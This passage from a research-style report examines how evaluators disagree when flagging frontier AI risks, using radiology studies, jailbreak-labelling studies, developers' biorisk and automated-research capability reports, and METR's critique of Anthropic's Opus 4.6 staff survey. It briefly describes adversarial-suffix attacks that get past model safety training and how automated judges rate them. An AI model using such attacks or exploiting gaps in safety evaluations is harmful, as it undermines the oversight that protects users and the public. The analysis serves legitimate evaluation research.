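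*Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019) moved the bar while keeping the cases fixed. Five radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least two months apart. Twenty of the women had cancer. In the first session, the radiologists could recall as many women as they liked, and they recalled between 18.5% and 34%. They could recall at most 30 women in the second session and at most 20 in the third.

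As the limit tightened, the median share of cancers that a radiologist caught fell from 80% to 65% and then 55%. The median share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 81% to 92% and then 95%.

Norsuddin and colleagues didn't report how often pairs of radiologists disagreed, but we can estimate it roughly from these medians. If the radiologists made their mistakes independently, a pair would disagree on about 31% of cases with no limit, 18% with the 30-woman limit and 14% with the 20-woman limit. The real figures are probably lower, because some healthy breasts look suspicious to everyone.

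The looser bar probably produced more disagreement in this experiment. But the limits both raised the bar and made five radiologists with different personal bars recall nearly the same number of women. A developer that lowers its bar with a vague phrase like "cannot be ruled out" may also make evaluators differ more in how many risks they flag.

### Labelling harmful answers

Researchers who test AI models face a similar problem when deciding whether an answer is harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automated evaluators judge the same 1,040 answers. The evaluators ranged from a list of refusal phrases to language models instructed to act as judges. The answers came from two older Llama models under an attack that adds odd strings of text to a request to get past the model's safety training.

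All eight evaluators agreed on 89% of the answers, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They agreed about the refusals but split on the remaining 112 answers, which included 39 of the 48 that a human had labelled as successful attacks.

Wan and colleagues also varied the cutoff while keeping the scores fixed. One AI judge rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting a 3 or higher as a success gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% because its scores clustered at 0 and 10. Lowering the cutoff has little effect on the success rate when few scores fall between the old cutoff and the new one.

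Some disagreements came from different definitions of harm. OpenAI's moderation tool, one of the evaluators, has no category for misinformation, and most of the successful attacks it missed were answers to misinformation requests. Others came from mistakes, such as when the same tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human labels came from a single person, so they don't show how often people would have disagreed.

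People disagree most about the middle of a harm scale. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used prompts that a safety filter had misclassified, and its raters agreed most often at the two ends of a four-point scale. When the ratings were reduced to harmful or not harmful, agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.55).

Replacing human raters with AI models doesn't eliminate disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of AI models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples, even when both models came from the same family. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that models also struggle with the texts that people find hard. In its more reliable datasets, the average agreement between a model and a human was about 0.89 on clear texts but 0.66 on texts that other humans had disagreed on.

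The same kind of rater can score very well or close to chance, depending on the share of easy cases. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 100 attacks, about half of them successful. The experts reached 95% agreement, and GPT-4 reached 88%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used only answers that one automated judge had called harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average when compared with human labels.

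The humans in that study seem to have found the task easier. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them. But the labellers only had to judge whether the model had tried to comply, not whether the instructions it gave would do any damage. The second judgement is much closer to the one needed to apply a capability threshold.

A single rater with a different bar can also lower agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined for the third round of labelling and found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning annotators. Agreement was 39% in that round and 66% across all rounds. An AI developer that got this result after bringing in a new assessor could easily conclude that the models had become harder to judge.

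### Grading dangerous capabilities

Expert graders of dangerous-capability tests also apply different standards. In *FUSE* (2026), three experts scored the same answers from 0 to 100. On the harm items, where a higher score means a more harmful answer, their average scores were 46.1, 43.7 and 36.3. If a developer set its bar at 40, the average score would be above it for two experts and below it for the third, so the third expert would raise the fewest flags despite being the strictest marker.

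*FUSE* also compared the experts with an AI grader. The grader ranked the models in the right order, but its absolute scores weren't reliable. The grader is therefore good enough for judging which of two models is more dangerous, but not for deciding a risk flag, which depends on whether a model is over a fixed line.

Agreement can be much higher when graders have a detailed rubric. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how well AI agents respond to computer break-ins, a security expert and three AI graders used the same rubric and agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of 0.94. (The weighting treats small differences in score as partial agreement.)

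*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) had eight people rate security threats in a payment system. They answered separate questions about each threat, and the researchers worked out an overall severity level from the answers instead of asking the raters to choose one. Pairs of raters ended up at the same level 92% of the time.

Better wording also helped in an older study. *HarmPot* (2024) asked annotators how much real-world harm a social media post could cause. Agreement on a kappa-like scale rose from 0.25 in the first round to 0.53 in the second, after the researchers revised the categories and clarified the guidelines, but it was still far below the figures for the security rubrics. Annotators still had to predict what people might do after reading a post, and evaluators make a similar prediction when they judge whether a model could help an attacker.

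The bar for a flag also affects how undecided evaluators count. The two experts in *MHSafeEval* (2026) judged whether 100 counselling dialogues were harmful, and each answered "neutral" for about one in ten. The researchers excluded those dialogues when they calculated agreement, but a developer has to decide whether to flag every model. If it requires proof of danger, "neutral" counts as a vote against the flag, but if it flags any model whose danger it can't rule out, "neutral" counts as a vote for it. An undecided expert would therefore side with different colleagues depending on the rule.

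### Changing the question but not the cases

No published experiment seems to have had evaluators judge the same frontier AI models under both a strict and a loose bar. Norsuddin and colleagues did something similar in medicine, and Wan and colleagues changed the cutoff for automated judges. The best evidence on changing the instructions comes from studies of everyday rules.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used 2,000 photos each of clothing, meals and dogs, along with 2,000 online comments. For every item, 20 people said whether it had certain features, such as a high sugar content. Another 20 people saw a rule that banned those features and said whether the item broke it. The rule depended only on those features, so the two groups should have given matching answers.

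People were less willing to say that an item broke the rule than to say it had a banned feature. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what the judgement was about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference.

The gap was usually larger for meals that people already disagreed about. The two questions produced significantly different answers for 63% of those meals, compared with 38% of all meals. Small changes in wording therefore seem to matter most when evaluators are already likely to disagree.

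For risk flags, this suggests that "Can the model do this?" and "Is the model over the threshold?" may get different answers even when the threshold is defined by that ability. If some assessors answer the first question and others the second, they may appear to disagree about the model when they don't. A developer that switches from asking evaluators for a verdict to collecting their impressions changes the question as well as the evidence. Balagopalan and colleagues mainly compared the two groups, so their results don't show which question causes more disagreement within a group.

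### From breast scans to AI models

Doctors, ordinary raters and automated judges all disagree most about ambiguous cases, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to frontier AI. It's less certain that lowering the bar will increase total disagreement. It did in the biopsy data because the lower bar was in a part of the scale where cases were harder to judge, and the same may or may not be true of AI capabilities.

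The kind of bar also matters. Regrouping the biopsy results lowers the level of disease that counts as positive, whereas AI developers have mostly accepted weaker evidence for the same level of danger. Mammogram recalls are a closer match, but radiologists can follow up with routine tests, such as a biopsy, that often settle whether the patient has cancer. An AI evaluator who can't rule out a capability may have no equivalent test.

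There are also far fewer AI models than mammograms. In the earlier example, lowering the bar by one standard deviation raised split votes from 12% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between separate groups of models, with one pair of evaluators per model, a researcher would need about 330 models under each bar. Having the same evaluators judge every model under both bars would require fewer models, but a developer that releases a few major models a year still can't learn much from its own record.

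Researchers don't need a reference answer to measure how often evaluators disagree. Without one, though, they can't tell whether the disagreement comes from mistakes, and even the biopsy study relied on an expert consensus instead of what later happened to the patients.

Lowering the bar makes it harder for evaluators to improve. Molins and colleagues found that radiologists who followed up the women they recalled for more tests were better at clearing healthy women. But a developer that flags a model and adds safeguards may never find out whether the model would have caused harm without them.

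Pathologists in the biopsy study who read the same case saw the same slide. AI evaluators often work with different model versions, tools and amounts of time, so they can disagree because they've seen different evidence. Sharing that evidence could settle some of their disputes, but it wouldn't have helped the pathologists.

Finally, some models may be harder to judge than others. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared people's ratings of outputs from eight model releases and found that ratings varied more for GPT-5 and several Claude Sonnet models than for the older GPT-4o. If that is part of a trend, evaluators could disagree more each year even if the bar for flagging risks stayed the same, and anyone relying on a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the increase to the new rules.

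## What developers' own capability reports show

Developers usually publish a long report on their tests and one verdict on behalf of the whole company, rather than every evaluator's answer about every model, which would be the ideal record of risk flags. But these reports cover real decisions about frontier models, which the experiments on raters don't. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger biological safeguards to a model without having shown that the model needed them.

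### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2. ASL-3 added tighter protection against model theft and filters that block help with weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model needs ASL-3 if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education to get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

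In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. The main biology results that Anthropic published in the system card, the public report that accompanies a new model, were these:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with volunteers | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
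| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 0.5, ruled in above 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| General laboratory questions | Human level on all four sets | Three of four | Close on three |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | One complete, workable design | None | None |

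In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, but every plan had critical failures. The ratio of the two scores, about 2.5, was within the range that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company decided it was too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

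This was reasonable, because groups that small couldn't reliably show whether the model's true ratio was above or below 2.8. Anthropic gave both averages a margin of 13 points. The ratio would be 3.25 if the true averages were 20% and 65%, and 2 if they were 30% and 60%.

The upper line was five times a baseline of 25%, which is 125%, as the research group Epoch AI pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100%, no model could have reached that line. Anthropic also had an alternative trigger, a raw gain of 0.8, which would be out of reach too if it meant 80 percentage points. If both were out of reach, the trial could have cleared Opus 4 or left the question open, but it could not have shown that the model was dangerous.

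Anthropic didn't apply its other thresholds mechanically either. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation, yet the company concluded that Sonnet 4 didn't need ASL-3. It weighed all the evidence together, including how much each model had improved on its predecessor. Someone who applied the thresholds one test at a time could have cleared Opus 4 based on the planning trial and called for more evaluation of Sonnet 4 based on the virology tasks.

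The qualitative evidence showed a clearer difference between the two models. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning them, with no fixed threshold. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. They found Sonnet 4 similar to the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Several outside red teams also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from anything they had tested. Anthropic cited this remark and Opus 4's better scores on some tests when it explained the activation.

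But Anthropic had partly made the decision before it had any of this evidence. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next frontier model the stronger protections even if it hadn't yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to improve them through use. An evaluator who thought Opus 4 was harmless could therefore have supported the flag as a way to practice using the safeguards.

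Anthropic's announcement doesn't resolve this ambiguity. It cites both the policy's requirement to act when a model isn't clearly below the threshold and a permission to use a higher standard than the company is sure it needs. The flag may therefore have been a finding about the evidence, made under the requirement, or a choice made under the permission, which needed no finding.

Anthropic was more confident about the next threshold up. It ruled out the need for ASL-4, whose biological threshold was substantial help to state weapons programmes. Opus 4 couldn't consistently complete the harder computational biology tasks, and red-teamers thought the model was unlikely to help experts much with new weapons.

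Anthropic also called its activation of the ASL-3 protections provisional. It could remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Nine months later, it reported that it had kept improving them. A company has little reason to finish investigating an old model once it has released a stronger one, so a provisional flag can easily become permanent without anyone determining whether the old model crossed the threshold.

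### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks online. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI argued that its previous models were already close to High, so several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model over the threshold. This guards against a real mistake, since evaluators who dismiss each slight improvement from one model to the next will never raise a flag. But it doesn't settle which model to flag. Someone could have made the same argument about OpenAI's earlier o3 model or saved it for the next release, so evaluators who accept the argument can still disagree about when to act on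 it.

No one would have identified the moment from the scores alone. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* describes the model's results on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as similar to o3's. The model scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It was the best of the tested models at fixing faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert.

The new model had improved at finding and combining sources. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version without the usual refusals. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, the new model failed too. Partway through the testing, the product apparently changed and began answering after one short burst of reasoning, and its scores on some questions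 fell below o3's. An evaluator who used it before that change and another who used it after could have disagreed without either making a mistake.

OpenAI also invited seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the model. They saw substantial potential for it to help users, particularly graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's wrong details could cause even semi-experienced people to lose months of work. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices. One evaluator might take the experts' findings as a sign that the model was near the threshold, while another might say that helping graduate students is different from helping novices.

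The flag also changed what evaluators had to judge. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that this was the first time OpenAI based a safety claim on its safeguards rather than on a lack of dangerous abilities. When a company does that, evaluators can stop arguing about whether the model crosses the capability threshold, but they have to decide whether those safeguards would stop a determined user.

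### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards, and sets separate, lower alert thresholds for early warning. An alert is meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment. It therefore includes a forecast, and the company can base it on test results, expert opinion or other information.

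An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If the company finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it can update the alert threshold instead. Because the threshold can change after a model reaches it, alerts from different years might not reflect the same standard.

The company used this system for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it judged that the model had enough knowledge about some weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold. It added safeguards as a precaution and said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. It defined that level as significant help to an actor with few resources that substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties.

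The model also reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity, but the company concluded that it was below the critical level and kept safeguards in place anyway. A summary table in the model card lists the weapons threshold as "more evaluation needed" and the cybersecurity ones as "not reached", so readers can tell which result is unresolved even though both came with extra safeguards. OpenAI's phrase "treat as High" gives an unresolved case the same label that a proven one would get.

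The separate line still requires judgement calls. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also withheld its threat scenarios to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't check how close Deep Think came. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for risks it considers significant but not severe.

### Agreement among the three companies

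Three companies raised similar flags within a few months, but each judged its own model, so the flags don't show that evaluators agree about the same case. The companies did use similar thresholds. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes developers as converging on help to non-experts as the trigger.

The companies also shared some tests and experts, so their evidence wasn't independent. All three used virology questions from SecureBio. Signature Science, a national security firm, helped develop Anthropic's long virology tasks and also assessed ChatGPT agent. This overlap makes the companies' errors more alike. If several companies flag any model they can't clear, they will all start raising flags when the shared tests become saturated, whether or not the models have become dangerous.

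Precautionary flags soon became routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats the wording about definitive evidence almost exactly. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the low-cost model. A flag that covers a company's whole range no longer distinguishes between those models. The wording was different in September, when OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

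Anthropic's uncertainty has meanwhile moved to a higher threshold. Its newer terms are CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic stated that the model had CB-1 abilities, rather than just treating it as if it did, and held its judgement about CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

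As the models improved, the lower threshold became easier to settle and the higher one harder, which partly fits the rival answer that evaluators disagree about whichever models are near the bar. This support is weak because each card gives the company's overall confidence, not how many of its evaluators were on each side. The evidence about the higher threshold is also fairly weak. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that most of Anthropic's conclusion depended on the model's failures in red-teaming with people.

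### The zone of ambiguity and the laboratory trial

The obvious way to resolve the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described in February 2026 is to test what people can do with a model in a real laboratory. Anthropic had supported a large trial and found the results ambiguous. It didn't name the trial, but its description fits *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published six days earlier.

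Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers held 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks from June to August 2025.

The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. One of these models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged a month before the trial began.

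The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

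After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Different bars turn that estimate into different verdicts:

- A developer that requires proof of any benefit wouldn't raise a flag, because the range includes 1.
- A developer that flags a model unless it can rule out a doubling would raise one, because the range extends past 2.
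- A developer that borrowed the 2.8 line from Anthropic's planning trial would just about clear the models. Anthropic set that line for written plans, though, and it may not suit laboratory work.

The range was wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The forecasts are also a reason for caution about softer evidence, since informed people overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much AI would help.

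Evaluators can reasonably disagree about how far these results apply to a real attacker. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Better-trained users might have got much more out of the models. But people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and the trial provided a working laboratory that an attacker would have to build or find. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

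*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, reports that in tests on computers, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in their odds of success. An evaluator who thinks attackers mainly lack knowledge will find that alarming, while one who thinks they lack practical skill will give more weight to the laboratory trial. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 system card that it was unsure how much knowledge and practical skill each mattered, so further results of either kind might not resolve the disagreement.

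The participants also got access to newer models during the trial, with GPT-5 added on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. By the time the results came out six months later, they provided little evidence about the newest models.

The delay matters more under a looser bar. If a slow trial shows that a model is dangerous, evaluators can usually assume that its more capable successors are too, but a reassuring result covers only the models used in the trial. Slow trials can therefore still provide the proof of danger that a strict bar requires, but they can rarely clear a new model under a looser bar, which flags any risk that evaluators can't rule out. Epoch AI suggested running laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. That would shorten the delay, but a company that releases models every few months would still release some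 before any study had covered them.

### What a single verdict leaves out

At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team wrote the capability report on Opus 4, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team critiqued it. The company's two decision-makers therefore had two opinions on the same evidence, which is what a study of disagreement needs. But Anthropic doesn't say in its public account of the decision whether the teams agreed. It also doesn't say how many outside red teams it consulted, so the "several" that found the model different could be a minority or nearly all of them.

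OpenAI came closer to publishing the data needed to measure disagreement. In a survey, the seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent rated its success on the tasks they attempted, and the system card gives their average score, about 7.7 out of 10. Five 8s and two 7s would produce that average, but so would four 10s, a 7, a 4 and a 3. If 5 were the passing mark, everyone in the first group would pass the model, while about 48% of the pairs of experts in the second group would disagree.

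"We cannot rule it out" is even less informative, because it can describe either shared doubt or a division between confident people. Suppose ten evaluators at one company all think there is a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold. At another company, five think the chance is 2% and five think it is 58%. Both groups average 30%, so both companies could publish the same sentence. The first group would all agree on whether to flag the model, but 56% of pairs in the second would disagree, whether the bar for a flag was 10% or 50%.

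These reports are therefore good evidence that developers now act on weaker proof, and that the evidence behind a single decision can conflict. They can't show whether evaluators disagree more often as a result, because they leave out the individual votes. Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 is a rare case of a developer asking many people separately.

### Caution and the meaning of a flag

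The case for precaution is strongest when safeguards impose little burden. In the earlier formula, the bar for a flag falls as a false alarm does less harm relative to a miss. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 filters to need only moderate extra computing power, and later described the cost of the whole standard as reasonable. A biological attack could kill a great many people, so even a small chance that Opus 4 was over the threshold could justify the filters. Testing also takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, so a developer that waits for proof may have to release a model without safeguards or hold it back.

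Outsiders have accepted versions of this argument. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Epoch AI concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in activating ASL-3. These two conclusions are consistent because the tests had made the danger plausible without proving it.

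But some false alarms inconvenience users. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Anthropic's Fable 5 to hand the conversation to a weaker model. Biologists who run into this often will probably want a higher bar than people who never ask such questions, even if both groups agree about the danger.

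The other complaint is that precaution makes a flag less informative. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) said the High classification means that the model can meaningfully help novices. That is the definition of High, but OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that the model met that definition.

A flag is generally weaker evidence of danger when the bar for raising it is lower, and Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a strict rule flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, while a precautionary rule flags 99% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. A reader who starts with a 10% belief that a model is dangerous should move to about 67% after a flag under the strict rule, but only to about 15% after a flag under the precautionary one.

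Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. In February 2026, it wrote that its own uncertainty had made for "a weak external case" for joint action. A company can protect its own model because a danger is possible, but governments and other companies will want to know how likely the danger is before taking on burdens of their own.

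By the same arithmetic, the absence of a flag is more informative under the precautionary rule. With the invented figures, an unflagged model has about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous under that rule, compared with about 1.2% under the strict rule. Anthropic's decision not to flag Sonnet 4 may therefore have been more reassuring than it would have been under the company's earlier practice. The absence of a flag stops being useful once a developer flags every model it releases.

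Developers could keep the early safeguards and give the early flag a different name. Google DeepMind already does something like this with its alert thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the Mythos 5 decision, notes that Anthropic added protections in response to CB-2 although it had judged that the model fell short of that threshold. The essay proposes keeping the main thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model removes. Each extra level would give evaluators something else to disagree about, but disagreement over whether to issue a warning should do less harm than disagreement over whether to hold back a release.

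## What surveys of staff and experts show

When survey organisers publish individual answers, readers can see disagreement that a developer's single verdict doesn't show. Anthropic did this for one decision about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and forecasting researchers have done it for the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak. How much people disagreed depended a lot on how the organisers worded the question and counted the answers.

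### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. The threshold at the time was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Test scores couldn't settle the question, and Anthropic concluded that most of the tests were saturated. On one set of research tasks, any score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. On a task about speeding up low-level code, Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold improvement. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the company's standard setup and 427-fold with an experimental one.

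Anthropic asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own area within three months. It told them to assume improvements to the model's tools and its scaffolding, which is the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

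Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view of the model. It published the result as 0 out of 16.

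The staff also estimated how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between jobs. Anthropic had included people in general research and infrastructure because its heaviest users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) adds that some of the staff's experience came from versions of the model before the final one.

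Because each person judged their own area, a split vote didn't necessarily mean that anyone disagreed. Opus 4.6 might have been able to replace a junior colleague on one team but not on another. Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many "yes" answers would put the model over the threshold, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many, across most or all areas of the company. Five "yes" answers out of 16 might not have been enough even if nobody had changed their mind.

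Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models could cross it in the near future. It also wrote the report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The other required safeguard, ASL-3 security, was already in place. Raising the flag would therefore have changed little in practice, which may have made it easier for everyone to accept the survey result.

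### METR's objections

The most detailed criticism of the survey is in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but didn't think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show this.

The lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

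This would be a serious gap for a developer that flags any model it can't rule out. Such a developer might want to know how many of its staff see at least a 10% chance. Even if all 16 people who answered Anthropic's question really did put the chance below 50%, anywhere from none to all of them could have put it at 10% or more. If eight did, 53% of pairs would disagree about a flag at that bar, the most possible among 16 people.

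METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic named the safety level at stake in the survey's title, and opened by telling staff that the survey was a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem, and nobody knows whether it changed any answers. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that small wording changes mattered most for meals that people already disagreed about, and five of the 16 respondents dissented here, which suggests that this was a hard case.

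METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than in a survey, although it had seen summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. Even without that pressure, the procedure was one-sided, because Anthropic checked only the people whose answers could move the result down. If the question was confusing enough for five people to overstate the model's ability, some of the other 11 may have understated it. If one in five of them did, checking everyone would have changed about two "no" answers to "yes".

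One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among the 16 who didn't think the model met the threshold. METR objected that this treated a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one didn't directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

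METR dropped a smaller complaint for the same reason. The survey question was about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left that word out of the Risk Report, which made the result sound a little stronger than it was. The word matters because, according to the system card, some staff thought Opus 4.6 would already qualify with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, and they could still answer "unlikely" to a question about modest improvements.

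METR also mentioned the small sample. If the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, a result of zero would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about 17% of that staff thinking the model qualified.

Some of METR's objections would have remained even with a better survey. METR argued that AI could dramatically speed up AI progress without fully replacing researchers, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction. It also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology. These objections concern what Anthropic was measuring, so two evaluators could disagree about them even if they agreed on everything Opus 4.6 can do.

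METR nevertheless reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, mainly because of outside evidence. It had its own test results, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also shared more information privately, which helped but wasn't enough. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

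Evidence from months of public use wasn't available in February, so an assessor who reasoned as METR did might have opposed Anthropic's verdict then and supported it by May. The AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took a similar position soon after the release. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, he said he didn't expect the model to be dangerous but called the process "flimsy", citing the 11 out of 16 figure and the potential for groupthink and social pressure.

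### What the five answers do to the result

Sixteen people make 120 pairs, and the share of those pairs that disagree depends on what one does with the five answers.

| How the answers are counted | Yes | No | Pairs that split |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, with "likely" and "already" both counting as yes | 5 | 11 | 46% |
| First answers, with only "already" counting as yes | 2 | 14 | 23% |
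| After follow-up, with the person who didn't answer keeping their first answer | 1 | 15 | 13% |
| After follow-up, leaving that person out | 0 | 15 | 0% |
| Anthropic's published count | 0 | 16 | 0% |

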